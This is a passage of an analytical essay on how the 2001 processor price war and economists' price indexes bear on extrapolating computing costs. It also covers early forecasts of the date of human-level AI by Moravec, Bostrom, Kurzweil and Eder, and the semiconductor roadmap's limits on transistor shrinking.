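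Intel's actual margins moved further than this. Goodin reported that its gross margin was 63% at the end of 2000, that Intel expected about 51% in the first quarter of 2001, and that one analyst thought it could fall to 40% by the end of the year. If production costs stayed constant, the drop to 51% would mean that prices fell 24%, equal to about seven months of progress, and the drop to 40% would mean that they fell 38%, equal to just under 13 months. Even selling at cost would have given buyers only 26 months of progress, and Intel could have done it only once. These figures probably overstate the effect of pricing, because idle plants raise the cost of each chip and so reduce the margin even when prices stay the same.

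Most of the rest of an 84% cut reflects the chip's ageing, which can be removed by comparing what the same money bought at different times. The 2 gigahertz Pentium 4 fell from $562 in late August 2001 to $163 in early September 2002, a drop equal to 32 months of Moore's Law. But over the same period, the Pentium 4 available for $193 went from 1.7 to 2.4 gigahertz. That 41% gain in clock speed equals nine months of Moore's Law and implies a doubling time of two years. Starting from about $250 gives nearly the same answer, since the chip near that price went from 1.8 to 2.53 gigahertz.

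Clock speed leaves out some of the improvement. By May 2002, Intel was charging the same price for Pentium 4s with twice the cache. Holding the price constant also doesn't remove the effect of changes in margin. The clock speed of $2,000 computers doubled in the six months to April 2001, a gain that would normally take 18 months, partly because Intel's profit shrank and partly because the Pentium 4 did less work per clock cycle than its predecessor.

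### How economists divided up the fall

Aizcorbe was working on the same problem during the price war, with data on Intel's processors from 1993 to 1999. MicroDesign Resources had estimated the price and number sold of each chip in every quarter, and the cost of manufacturing each chip, including labour, materials and wear on equipment but not research.

The first step was to build a quality-adjusted price index. It tracks each chip's price from one quarter to the next and averages the changes, giving more weight to chips with higher revenue. Suppose Intel launches a new chip at $800 every quarter and cuts its price to $600 the quarter after. The newest chip always costs $800, but the index falls by 25% a quarter. The method assumes that buyers pay the extra $200 because the new chip is better, so a constant price for the newest chip counts as a falling price for a given quality.

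The index for Intel's chips fell by an average of 24.4% a quarter, halving about every eight months, while the average price of a chip fell by only 0.5% a quarter. Aizcorbe then removed the effect of margins by replacing the change in average price with the change in average manufacturing cost. This cost-based index fell by 20.8% a quarter. Thinner margins therefore accounted for 3.6 percentage points, or about 15%, of the fall.

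Intel's processors sold for about 8.5 times their manufacturing cost in 1993 and 3.7 times in 1999. That ratio fell by an average of about 3.5% a quarter over the 24 quarters in between.

Individual years differed widely from the average. In 1998, when a recession in Asia weakened demand for electronics, the price index fell by 38% a quarter and the cost-based index by 26%, so shrinking margins accounted for 12 percentage points of the fall in prices. In 1994 and 1996 margins rose, and prices fell more slowly than costs. A forecaster who ignored margins would have made a small error when using six years of prices, but could have made a large one when using a single bad year. In 2001 Intel faced both weak demand and a stronger competitor.

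In the 2005 version, Aizcorbe weighted the average prices by sales and attributed a larger share to margins, almost 6 points of the 24. Aizcorbe kept that estimate in the published article, *Why Did Semiconductor Price Indexes Fall So Fast in the 1990s?* (2006). Aizcorbe also found that the manufacturing cost of a chip rose by 3.7% a quarter. Costs dropped sharply within a family of chips, and the last Pentium cost less than half as much to make as the first. But the first Pentium II cost more than twice as much to make as the last Pentium. Intel was spending more on each chip and getting much more computing out of it, so almost all of the fall in the index came from better chips.

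This depends on how much better the new chips were, which the index measures by what people paid. In late August 2002 the 2.8 gigahertz Pentium 4 cost 2.6 times as much as the 2.53 gigahertz one. If price measured quality exactly, an 11% faster clock made the chip 160% better. Few people buy the most expensive chip, so it has little weight in the index, but the example shows how a premium for the latest model can be counted as quality. The clock speed of Intel's average chip rose by about 9% a quarter between 1993 and 1999, doubling roughly every two years, while the index implied that quality rose by 24% a quarter. Aizcorbe took the gap to mean that buyers cared about more than speed. Part of the gap may also have come from the premium for novelty.

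Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, calculated how fast technology alone could lower prices. The cost of a component is the cost of processing each unit of silicon area, multiplied by the area of the chip and divided by the number of components on it. Flamm assumed that the cost per area stays constant and that the industry follows its traditional pattern, in which a new feature size arrives every three years and the number of components on a chip quadruples. Because each component takes up half as much area as before, the chip only doubles in size. The cost per component therefore halves every three years, a fall of 21% a year.

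Prices had actually fallen by about 30% a year from the mid-1970s to the mid-1990s. Flamm attributed the difference to better design, which had kept the growth of memory chips to about 1.4 times per generation, instead of the doubling implied by the simple calculation. Putting 1.4 into the calculation gives a fall of 30% a year, which is expected because Flamm had taken the figure from the same memory chips whose prices he was explaining.

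In the late 1990s the industry began to introduce a new feature size every two years. On the same assumptions, prices should have fallen by 41% a year, or by 50% if designers had stopped chips growing altogether. Intel's processor prices fell by 62% a year from the end of 1995 to the end of 1999. Flamm concluded that a substantial part of this decline had to be temporary, caused by factors such as weak demand and fiercer competition, and expected the rate to settle at somewhat more than 40%.

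Flamm's calculation covers the cost of components, whereas the price indexes also count improvements in what a processor does with them. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel (2006), in *Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress*, separated the two. They took Intel's operating profit and costs from its annual accounts, including research this time, and divided the costs by the number of transistors in all the processors it shipped. Whatever part of the price change the margin and the cost per transistor could not explain, they treated mainly as improvement in quality. Their results, in percentage points a year, were:

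| | 1988–1994 | 1994–2001 | 2001–2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality-adjusted price | −30.0 | −63.1 | −40.5 |
| Change in margin | +2.8 | −5.3 | +11.2 |
| Cost per transistor | −32.1 | −34.7 | −25.5 |
| Other quality change | +0.2 | −25.0 | −23.4 |

(A small term for the interaction between margin and cost makes up the difference.)

Over the seven years to 2001, processor prices adjusted for quality fell by an average of 63% a year (middle column). The price of the 2 gigahertz Pentium 4 fell only a little more steeply during the price war, by 71% between August 2001 and September 2002. Cuts of this kind made news in 2001, but the lower starting prices of new chips were more unusual.

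Flamm was right that the fall would slow to about 40% a year, but he was less successful in explaining why the earlier rate had been so high. If the excess had been temporary, the last row of the table should have shrunk after 2001, but it hardly changed. Aizcorbe and colleagues attribute most of that row to better processor designs, with more cache and faster connections to memory, and to the spread of the internet, which made people willing to pay for speed. The slowdown came from the other two rows, as Intel's margin recovered from its low point in 2001 and its measured cost per transistor fell more slowly. How much each contributed depends on where the periods are divided. Starting the last period in 2000 reduces the effect of the margin from 16 points to 5.

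Even the slower fall in costs turned out not to be technological. Intel gave Aizcorbe and colleagues figures for the production cost per transistor of its most advanced high-volume processors. The figures exclude research costs and cheaper models. Production cost per transistor fell by a fairly steady 35% a year from 1995 to 2005, halving about every 20 months. The fall did not speed up when prices collapsed in 2001 or slow down afterwards. For a two-year cycle, Flamm's calculation gives a fall of 29% a year without design improvements and 41% with them, and Intel's 35% lies between the two.

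Computing kept getting cheaper to make throughout the price war, at much the same rate as before, and the size of the price cuts was almost no guide to that rate. Technical progress did not speed up with the cuts of 2001 or slow down with the milder price falls of the next three years.

### Evidence that was better than prices

Most of this analysis appeared after 2002, but people at the time had more direct evidence of progress in manufacturing. Intel began selling processors with 130-nanometre features in 2001, two years after it introduced 180-nanometre ones. The smaller features cut the area of a transistor by almost half. In 1999 the industry's roadmap had forecast a return to the slower three-year cycle, but manufacturers reached 130 nanometres a year ahead of that forecast.

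*The Increase In Chip Speed Is Accelerating, Not Slowing* (Markoff, 2002), a February New York Times report, described how the industry had shrunk the gate, the part of a transistor that switches the current. The most advanced chips had gates 90 nanometres long, while the roadmap of two years earlier had expected 140. Markoff took this as a sign that processor speeds would go on rising faster than Moore's Law implied.

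A shorter gate makes a transistor faster but doesn't necessarily make it cheaper. Christoph Wasshuber of the chipmaker Texas Instruments made this point in reply to Eder, who expected AMD's planned 65-nanometre chips to cut costs by a factor of 20 by 2006. Wasshuber took the 65 nanometres to be the length of the gate. He wrote that a chip's area depended on the spacing between its parts, then about 300 nanometres, and that the new equipment would cost more. He expected costs to fall by a factor of two to five. Going from 130 to 65 nanometres reduces area by a factor of four, which is within his range.

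Another subscriber suggested where the factor of 20 came from. A chip of 80 square millimetres in 2006 would take up 320 square millimetres with current technology and cost 20 times as much to make. Nobody would make such a large chip, so the useful comparison for Eder was between a current 80-square-millimetre chip and one of the same size in 2006.

Prices could also be useful if there were enough of them. Bob Drzyzgula, who joined the discussion of Eder's figures on the same day, had collected years of Intel prices and test scores and fitted a trend at each price level from $150 to $800. He found that speed at a given price had doubled every 15 to 17 months, but he used 18 months for the rest of his analysis because the economists he was writing for were used to it. Drzyzgula warned that he was not a statistician, but his method was better than watching for price cuts because it compared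 chips of the same price, which removes the effect of ageing, and covered enough years for swings in margin to matter less. His doubling time also lies between the two years that clock speed alone suggests and the eight months of Aizcorbe's index.

### Price cuts and AI dates on the mailing lists

Searches of the Extropians and SL4 archives found no post that uses Intel's or AMD's price cuts to estimate a date for human-level AI, though one may exist among so many messages. The posts that connect chip news with the future of AI are about technology rather than prices.

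Bradbury's are the best examples of technical arguments. In December 2000 he calculated that if Intel really could produce 70-nanometre chips by 2005, it would be five to eight years ahead of the industry's 1997 roadmap. He wanted to see whether the next roadmap agreed with "the Intel Press department". In November 2001, with the price war in its eighth month, he took Intel's new transistor as a sign of the Singularity for technical reasons. It leaked less current and used a new insulating material, and people had feared that Moore's Law would stop without one. He also doubted that a conventional chip could run at the advertised terahertz speed, because the clock signal would not cross it in time.

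Eder came closest to an argument from prices. In a March 2002 post to SL4, Eder updated a running estimate of the cost of building a cluster of ordinary computers, and noted that it had dropped another 10% in two months. At that rate it would halve every 13 months. From the current cost, Eder estimated that affordable human-level AI was about 3.5 doublings away. The available text of the post does not mention the price war or discuss why costs were falling.

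The reason for the price cuts could have mattered a good deal. Suppose that technology halves the cost of computing every 18 months, and that in one year margins also fall from 60% to 50%. Prices that year will fall by about half. As long as margins stay at 50%, each future price level will arrive about six months earlier than it otherwise would have. But a forecaster who takes that year as typical will conclude that prices halve every 12 months, and will expect 3.5 doublings of computing per dollar to take 42 months instead of 63. That is a difference of 21 months, more than three times the real effect of the lower margins.

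Processor price cuts affected Eder's own figure less than the headlines would suggest. Eder put the cost of 100 TFlops at $39.7 million, or $397 per gigaflop. At that rate, a computer with one 1.3 gigahertz AMD chip, which Eder rated at about 1.8 gigaflops, would cost about $710. AMD's 1.4 gigahertz Athlon had cost $125 in October, so the processor accounted for less than a fifth of the total. Halving its price would have made the whole computer about 9% cheaper, a drop that Moore's Law would produce in less than three months.

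## How a date for human-level AI was read off the price of computing

By 2001 forecasters had a familiar way to estimate the date of human-level AI from the price of computing. They estimated how much computing a human brain does and how much a given sum of money would buy, then extended the trend in price-performance to the year when that sum would buy a brain's worth. In July 2001 Yudkowsky reposted an earlier letter to the magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal* that mentioned "the most famous projection" of this kind, which gave 2035. Yudkowsky considered both its figure for the brain and its rate of growth obsolete.

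### The formula

The calculation fits on one line:

years to wait = doubling time × log2(hardware threshold ÷ computing affordable now) + time for software

The hardware threshold is the amount of computing that the forecaster thinks human-level AI needs. "Computing affordable now" is a budget divided by today's price per unit of computing. Dividing the threshold by this amount gives the factor by which price-performance must grow, and the base-2 logarithm of that factor is the number of doublings needed. The last term covers whatever still has to happen once the hardware is affordable, such as writing the programs or putting the machines to work.

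In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) pressed Moravec on how closely progress in AI followed computing power, and Moravec answered with a simplified model that has every term except the last. In the model, a researcher's computer does 100 MIPS in the first year, human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year. The computer has to become a million times more powerful, which takes just under 20 doublings, so the model produces human-level AI in year 20.

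The predicted date depends on the logarithm of the computing threshold, so it is not very sensitive to errors about the brain. A threshold ten times higher adds only 3.3 doublings, which take about three years if price-performance doubles every 12 months and five years if it doubles every 18. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, relied on this when he wrote that an error of several orders of magnitude would shift his dates by "a relatively small number of years". With a doubling time of three years, though, the same tenfold error adds ten years, and if growth stops, it can mean the threshold is never reached.

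### Estimating the brain's computing power

Moravec based his threshold of 100 million MIPS on the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* he estimated that the retina detects edges and movement at a million points, ten times a second. Robot-vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS, to do the retina's job. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, and multiplying 1,000 MIPS by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

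Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency, which would explain why he and Deep Blue were so evenly matched. This is weak support, because Moravec gave no separate reason for choosing one thirtieth.

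Anders Sandberg, in the same set of commentaries, doubted that the retina was typical, because it is flat and highly specialised, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He also counted neurons, found only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many in the brain as in the retina, and concluded that Moravec's figure might be 10 to 100 times too small. But multiplying by this smaller ratio gives only 1 to 10 million MIPS, so his neuron count implies that Moravec's figure is too large. Sandberg's other estimate did support a higher figure. He counted the signals passing between groups of about 100 cortical neurons, allowed one instruction for each signal, and got 10 billion MIPS.

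Moravec replied that volume was a better guide than the number of neurons, since evolution could as easily build two small neurons as one large one. He conceded that he could not tell whether the retina did more or less computing for its size than the rest of the brain.

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, took Moravec's 10^14 operations a second as the low end of a range. For the high end, he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses (connections between neurons) per neuron, 100 signals a second per synapse, and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he rounded to 10^17. Kurzweil used the same method but assumed 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations a second per connection, and got 2 × 10^16.

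Bostrom's two figures differ by a factor of a thousand, partly because they assume different levels of programming knowledge. The high figure is the computing power needed to simulate every neuron separately. The low one allows 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which Moravec admitted was probably too few to simulate one. He was assuming efficient programs that reproduce what a group of a thousand neurons does together. Bostrom thought such programs likely, because large pools of neurons often fire in unison to be detectable above the noise, and a program would not have to repeat the same signal thousands of times. But he noted that if people could learn how to simplify the groups only by first building a whole artificial brain, the more efficient method would arrive too late to help build the first one.

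### What counts as affordable

| Estimate | Hardware threshold (operations a second) | Machine | Hardware available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10^14 | costs about $1,000 | 2020s |
| Bostrom, low | 10^14 | fastest supercomputer | 2004–2008 |
| Bostrom, high | 10^17 | fastest supercomputer | 2015–2024 |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10^16 | costs $1,000 | about 2023 |
| Eder, low | 10^14 | costs $3 million | 2008 |
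| Eder, high | 10^17 | costs $3 million | 2023 |

Moravec and Bostrom used the same threshold in the first two rows, but their dates are more than ten years apart because they assumed different budgets. Bostrom mentions a supercomputer that the American government had ordered for $94 million. That is 94,000 times Moravec's $1,000, or between 16 and 17 doublings. At 12 to 18 months per doubling, that many doublings would take 17 to 25 years.

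Bostrom's dates can be checked against the speed of the fastest computer in December 1997, which did 1.5 trillion operations a second. His low threshold was 67 times higher, or six doublings away, so the formula gives 2004 for a doubling time of 12 months and 2007 for 18. The high threshold was 16 doublings away, which gives 2014 and 2022 for the same doubling times. His own dates are the same or up to two years later. Bostrom added that AI researchers might wait up to another decade for access to such a machine. He also thought that Moore's Law had little predictive power beyond about 15 years, or after 2012. Both of his dates for the high threshold are later, so they depend on growth he was not prepared to predict from the trend alone.

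Moravec had rejected supercomputers, arguing that nobody would tie up a rare $20 million machine to produce one artificial human when millions of inexpensive real ones were available. A reader, David Villa, replied in the commentaries that it might be worth $20 million just to prove it could be done, and that for $30 or $40 million the result might be cleverer than a person and able to design its own successors. Moravec answered that the cost would be hundreds of millions of dollars at least, and that hardly anyone with that much money believed the project would pay off. He preferred to work patiently towards AI "around 2020" with whatever computers he could afford.

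Hanson had asked why, if progress depended on how powerful a typical researcher's computer was, one shouldn't dismiss most of the researchers and spend the budget on supercomputers for the rest. In Moravec's model, a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations succeed in year 20, while ten researchers with $10 million of computing a year each have enough power by year 14. But Moravec didn't believe that ten people could get through all the necessary trial and error in that time. He therefore accepted that the number of attempts also limits progress, which his formula leaves out.

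His $1,000 is hard to defend as the price at which a machine becomes worth buying. Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, calculated that a $1,000 artificial brain working 40 hours a week for a few years would cost 16 cents an hour. People would pay far more than that for the work. Grace thought someone would build a human-level machine once the hardware cost about $1 million, roughly what it would earn in three years of nonstop work at $50 an hour. Raising the budget a thousandfold brings the date forward by ten doublings, or a little over a decade at the rate Grace used.

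The estimated date also depends on the kind of hardware assumed. Kurzweil assumed that from 2000 onwards computers would use circuits designed for brain-like calculations, which he thought were at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary processors. He estimated that this saved about six years. In the 1998 discussion Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, guessed that a good desktop computer with less than $6,000 of reprogrammable chips added would match Deep Blue, and concluded that the hardware for human-level AI already existed. Moravec pointed out that the advantage of special hardware tended not to last. Modems, for example, had needed their own chips until ordinary processors became fast enough to do the job in software.

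### Time for software

Bostrom made what he called "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would need about 15 years, until 2012, to learn enough about the brain for programmers to copy its methods. Hardware would be developed at the same time, so human-level AI would arrive when the slower of the two was finished. On his low threshold, the hardware would be ready by 2008 at the latest and the software around 2012, so a four-year delay in computing would not have changed the date.

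If the software work can start only when the hardware is cheap, the two periods are added together, and every year's delay in hardware delays AI by a year. Eder used this version. Moravec's model has no separate software term, because he expected programs to improve as fast as the researchers' computers. Hanson disputed this for fields where programs lacked knowledge rather than speed. Kurzweil called hardware necessary but not sufficient, and expected the software to come mainly from scanning brains in enough detail to copy their design.

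### Kurzweil's accelerating growth

The formula uses one doubling time from start to finish. Kurzweil, who thought that doubling times were shrinking, instead fitted a curve to the record of twentieth-century machines:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) ÷ 100) − 11)

For 2001 this gives 4.5 billion calculations a second, doubling about every 14 months. By 2023 the doubling time falls to 11 months, and late that year $1,000 buys the 2 × 10^16 calculations a second that Kurzweil thought a brain needed. With a constant doubling time of 14 months, that would have happened in 2027. The acceleration he insisted on therefore made his forecast for a single brain only three or four years earlier.

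The acceleration matters much more for later dates. Kurzweil expected that around 2049, $1,000 would buy the computing power of the whole human race, which he took to be 10 billion brains. Without the acceleration, that would happen in about 2067.

### Eder's estimate of January 2003

Eder based the budget on the value of the machine's work. In an SL4 thread called *Dating TEOTWAWKI* ("the end of the world as we know it"), Eder valued a computer that did a design engineer's work around the clock at about $3 million. Eder had explained this figure the previous March, assuming that a technical professional cost an employer a total of $120,000 a year, that a computer could work five times as many productive hours, and that the hardware should pay for itself in five years. Multiplying $120,000 by five times the hours and by five years gives $3 million.

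The assumption about hours is reasonable, since a fifth of the 8,760 hours in a year is about 1,750, close to a normal working year. The calculation leaves out electricity and upkeep. Counting them would lower the price worth paying for the machine, but even halving the $3 million would delay the date by only one doubling period.

In January 2003 Eder took a brain to be equivalent to between 100 and 100,000 TFlops, the same range as Bostrom's. Dividing $3 million by 100 TFlops gives $30,000 per TFlop, and dividing it by 100,000 gives $30. Those were the two prices at which a machine would become cheaper than an engineer, a point Eder called "economic crossover". Eder expected computing to reach the first price in 5 years, in 2008, and the second in 20, in 2023. Eder then added seven years for putting the computers to good use, which placed the Singularity between 2015 and 2030.

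The two crossover prices differ by a factor of 1,000, or ten halvings, and Eder placed them 15 years apart, which implies that the price halves every 18 months. At that rate, the price falls by a factor of ten in five years, so a TFlop must have cost about $300,000 when Eder was writing. This fits Eder's March 2002 price of $397,000 per TFlop, which would have fallen to $270,000 after ten months at the same rate.

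### Changing the doubling time

Eder's range of 15 years looks like a generous allowance for error, but all of it comes from uncertainty about the brain. The budget, the starting price, the seven years for deployment and the doubling time are the same at both ends. With $300,000 per TFlop in January 2003 and everything else as Eder had it, other rates of growth give these dates:

| Growth in price-performance | 100 TFlops affordable | Singularity, low brain estimate | 100,000 TFlops affordable | Singularity, high brain estimate |
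|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 12 months | 2006 | 2013 | 2016 | 2023 |
| Doubles every 18 months (Eder) | 2008 | 2015 | 2023 | 2030 |
| Doubles every 36 months | 2013 | 2020 | 2043 | 2050 |
| Doubles every 18 months, then stops at the start of 2012 | 2008 | 2015 | never | never |

The first and third rows roughly cover the range of doubling times in dispute, from Kurzweil's one year to the three years in the chip industry's roadmap. Going from the first row to the third moves the early date by seven years and the late date by 27, because computing needed only 3.3 more doublings to reach the low estimate for the brain but 13.3 to reach the high one. The exact rate therefore mattered little to anyone who accepted the low estimate.

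The last row is based on Finney's warning in May 2002 that the chip industry had about ten years of progress left. Six doublings fit between January 2003 and the start of 2012, which would bring the price of a TFlop down to about $4,700, so $3 million would buy 640 TFlops. If a brain needs no more than that, the halt doesn't change the date. If it needs 100,000 TFlops, the machine costs $470 million and, without further progress, never becomes cheaper than the engineer.

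A slow doubling followed by a halt would have been worse than either alone. With a doubling time of 36 months and a halt at the start of 2012, the price of a TFlop would have stayed at $37,500, just above even the low estimate's crossover price of $30,000.

Moravec later revised his own date for a similar reason. Grace quotes him as writing in 2009 that the fall in computing costs had slowed since 1990, and that closing the remaining gap would take another 20 or 30 years. He still put the threshold at 100 million MIPS, and he estimated that a home computer ran at about 10,000 MIPS. The gap was therefore 13.3 doublings, which means he was assuming one doubling every 18 to 27 months. In 1998 he had thought that performance was doubling every 12 months.

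### Were the inputs too uncertain?

About an hour after Eder's post, Michael LaTorra replied that the reasoning seemed sensible but that three inputs were too uncertain to help much in dating the Singularity: the computing power of a brain, the cost of computing, and the time needed to put the machines to use. He thought that time might be much shorter than it had been for personal computers. He cited a program, running on a thousand Pentium processors, that had reinvented 15 patented inventions by simulated evolution.

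In Eder's formula, the cost of computing was the smallest source of uncertainty, because anyone could look up prices and a twofold error would have moved the date by 18 months. Removing the seven years for deployment makes the range 2008 to 2023. Uncertainty about the brain accounts for all 15 years between those dates. LaTorra was right about the brain and partly right about deployment, but he did not mention the doubling time, which could move the later date further than any of these three factors.

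Estimates of the brain's computing power have not become much more precise since. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He estimated that matching the brain takes 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second, a wider range than Eder's, and that 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough. Carlsmith also reworked Moravec's method. The retina does more than find edges and movement (it can anticipate motion, for example), and more accurate computer models of its output need at least 10,000 times as much computing as Moravec allowed. Scaling up from the retina to the brain could multiply the figure by anything from a thousand to a million, depending on whether one compares neurons, volume, energy or something else.

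Two papers from 2026 are no more definite. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* adopts Carlsmith's 10^15. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* reports a range of 10^15 to 10^17 in the literature and adds that the question has "no canonical answer". Carlsmith's preferred figure, the best modern guess, equals 1,000 TFlops. In Eder's model, that gives a date of 2020 if growth continues. After a halt in 2012, $3 million would buy only 640 TFlops, so at Carlsmith's figure a stall would have mattered.

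Eder's range was uncertain, but it would still have been useful to a reader in 2003 who had no other basis for a date. The figures implied that human-level AI was very unlikely before about 2010 and worth preparing for by 2030. They were not precise enough to support a choice between 2015 and 2030, and they did not show what would happen if the doubling time changed.

### Whether the brain is a guide at all

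Yudkowsky later objected to the comparison with the brain itself, in response to a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. The forecast, usually called "biological anchors", used the brain and its evolution to estimate how much computing it would take to train an AI able to transform the economy. Holden Karnofsky, also of Open Philanthropy, quotes Yudkowsky's criticism at length in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. Yudkowsky argued that even if Moravec had been right about the biology, Moravec did not know that people could "put in X amount of compute and get out Y result". An AI need not use computing the way a brain does, and the amount it needs depends on how much its builders know.

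If Yudkowsky is right, the hardware threshold in the formula falls as people learn how to build AI. It would then have no fixed value for better neuroscience to measure, and nobody could tell how fast it falls from a chart of computer prices. The early estimates already show some sign of this, since much of the difference between 10^14 and 10^17 came from assumptions about how cleverly programmers could simplify groups of neurons.

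A postscript that Bostrom added in October 2005 also supports the objection. In it, he said that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second, more than Moravec's figure for the brain, and that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. The hardware had passed Bostrom's low threshold within his predicted dates. He had allowed up to ten years for researchers to get access to it and had put the software at 2012, so this doesn't refute him. But it does show that this much computing power was not enough when nobody knew what software to run on it.

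Karnofsky mainly replied that a brain-based estimate can set a rough latest date for human-level AI. If a brute-force method would produce it with a certain amount of computing, it should arrive by the time that amount is affordable, and a better method would only make it arrive earlier. He also defended Moravec's 1988 forecast of human-level AI between 2010 and 2020. Although Karnofsky himself expected transformative AI around 2060, he found the forecast impressive compared with the common view that nothing of the kind was coming.

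The upper-limit argument is stronger for Cotra's forecast than for those of 1998 to 2003. Cotra counted the computing needed to train an AI, and training is a way of producing the software. Moravec and Eder counted only the computing needed to run one, so their thresholds are upper limits only if someone already has the program. Carlsmith made the same distinction, and said his own figure was conditional on having the right software, "which may be very hard to create". Moravec expected factories to train robots on supercomputers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the robots' own computers, and then to copy the results into every robot, but he left the training computers out of his threshold.

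Scott Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), offers some evidence on who was right. Cotra's central date, in the 2050s, now looks about 20 years too late. Most of the error came from underestimating how quickly better methods reduce the computing needed for a given result. Cotra assumed an improvement of about 30% a year, and the actual figure was about 200%. The brain-based thresholds were not the problem, since keeping only the most plausible one hardly changes the result.

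This partly supports both sides. Yudkowsky had also expected a new kind of AI that would make such calculations irrelevant, and Alexander finds that none has appeared. But the threshold did fall much faster than the forecast allowed for, and this is the part of Yudkowsky's objection that matters most for Eder's model, which keeps its two thresholds fixed for 20 years. If they had been falling as well, all the dates in the table would be earlier, and the "never" in its last row might become a year, because a threshold that keeps falling can eventually be low enough for computers to meet even after they stop getting cheaper.

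## What could have stopped the doubling

The halt in 2012 that turned some of Eder's dates into "never" came from Finney's email of 19 May 2002. Finney expected transistors to become too small to work within about ten years. But price-performance could also stop improving while smaller transistors were still possible. A factory able to make them might cost more than its chips could earn. Or customers might stop paying extra for faster chips, which would leave chipmakers with less reason and less money to develop them.

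### Finney's figures and the industry's

Finney was passing on an article from the trade newspaper EE Times about the end of CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor), the standard way of building chips from silicon transistors. He expected transistor gates to be 45 nanometres long in 2003, 35 in 2005 or 2006, and 10 by 2012, when he thought the existing technology would fail.

Reducing gates from 45 to 10 nanometres, a factor of 4.5, takes 4.3 shrinks by a factor of √2 each (log 4.5 / log √2). Over nine years, that is about one shrink every two years, the slower of the two versions of Moore's Law that Finney mentioned. With a shrink every 18 months, gates would have reached the 10-nanometre limit in 2009.

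Tuomi also argued that exponential growth soon reaches any fixed limit. He exaggerated, however, when he wrote that a tenfold error in estimating the limit would change the date of reaching it by a few months at most. A tenfold increase in the number of components on a chip takes 3.3 doublings, or five years at 18 months per doubling.

The industry's own forecast was slightly more generous than Finney's. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition* (2001), or ITRS, drew on 839 experts from five regions. Allan, Edenfeld, Joyner and colleagues (2002), in *2001 Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors*, summarised its forecasts, including these for desktop processors:

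| Year | Gate length (nanometres) | Clock speed (gigahertz) | Cost per transistor (millionths of a cent) | Maximum power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 65 | 1.7 | 107 | 61 |
| 2004 | 37 | 4.0 | 38 | 85 |
| 2007 | 25 | 6.7 | 13 | 104 |
| 2010 | 18 | 11.5 | 4.7 | 120 |
| 2013 | 13 | 19.3 | 1.7 | 138 |
| 2016 | 9 | 28.8 | 0.6 | 158 |

The roadmap gives 45 nanometres for 2003, as Finney does, but doesn't reach 10 until about 2015, because the experts expected the industry to return to a new feature size every three years. They agreed with Finney that the shrinking of CMOS would probably end then. In the chapter on devices, put online by the Semiconductor Industry Association (2018), they gave 2016 as the likely latest date, with gates of 9 nanometres. In a February 2002 article, Solomon, a researcher at IBM, put the limit at about 15 nanometres for the fastest chips and 25 for low-power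 ones.

The roadmap's tables mark in red every requirement that no known manufacturing method could meet. The experts called the point where these requirements would begin to block further shrinking the "Red Brick Wall". The 1999 edition had placed it in 2005, but in the 2001 edition it could come as early as 2003.

However, red marked problems that needed a breakthrough, not ones known to be impossible, and the industry had a good record of finding breakthroughs. Electronic Design's *Will Analog Circuits Continue Scaling With CMOS?* (2002) reported that in the early 1990s many pessimists had expected CMOS to fail as gates approached 100 nanometres. By 2001 gates had reached 65 nanometres. According to Semiconductor Digest, the 2001 roadmap was running about two years ahead of the 1999 one. This record was a good reason to doubt that progress would stop in 2003, but it was weaker evidence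 about 2012 or 2016, when parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms across.

### Leakage, heat and variation

A transistor's gate controls the current in the silicon beneath it through a thin insulating layer. A shorter gate has to sit closer to the silicon to keep control, so the layer must get thinner as the gate shrinks. Once the layer is only a few atoms thick, electrons begin to pass through it by quantum tunnelling, and the transistor wastes power even when switched off. The ITRS already considered layers thinner than 2 nanometres impractical for many devices that had to use little power on standby. *Solutions to CMOS scaling limits are appearing, conference hears* (Lammers, 2000) gave 1.5 nanometres as the thickness at which reliability became a problem.

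Electrons can also leak through the silicon under the gate. Switching a transistor off raises an energy barrier against them, but some always have enough heat energy to get over it. Lower voltages make the barrier lower, so more electrons get over it. Solomon considered this the main source of leakage in 2002, but thought tunnelling was catching up.

Intel's announcement of December 2000 raised the question of leakage on the Extropians list. In *Moore's `Law' still on track to 2005*, Broderick (2000) posted a news report of a transistor 30 nanometres wide, which Intel expected to lead to chips with 400 million transistors running at up to 10 gigahertz. An Intel analyst said the transistor showed that there was no fundamental barrier until the middle of the decade. Broderick was not surprised, and commented that "we need to know about 2015". Bradbury thought the transistor's insulating layer,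 three atoms thick, sounded too thin. He wrote that Bell Labs had shown that manufacturers could not make layers thinner than about ten atoms reliably enough.

Bradbury had also wondered whether the next roadmap would agree with Intel's press department. Its gate size for 2005, 32 nanometres, agreed with Intel's, but its speed for that year, 5.2 gigahertz, was about half of Intel's figure.

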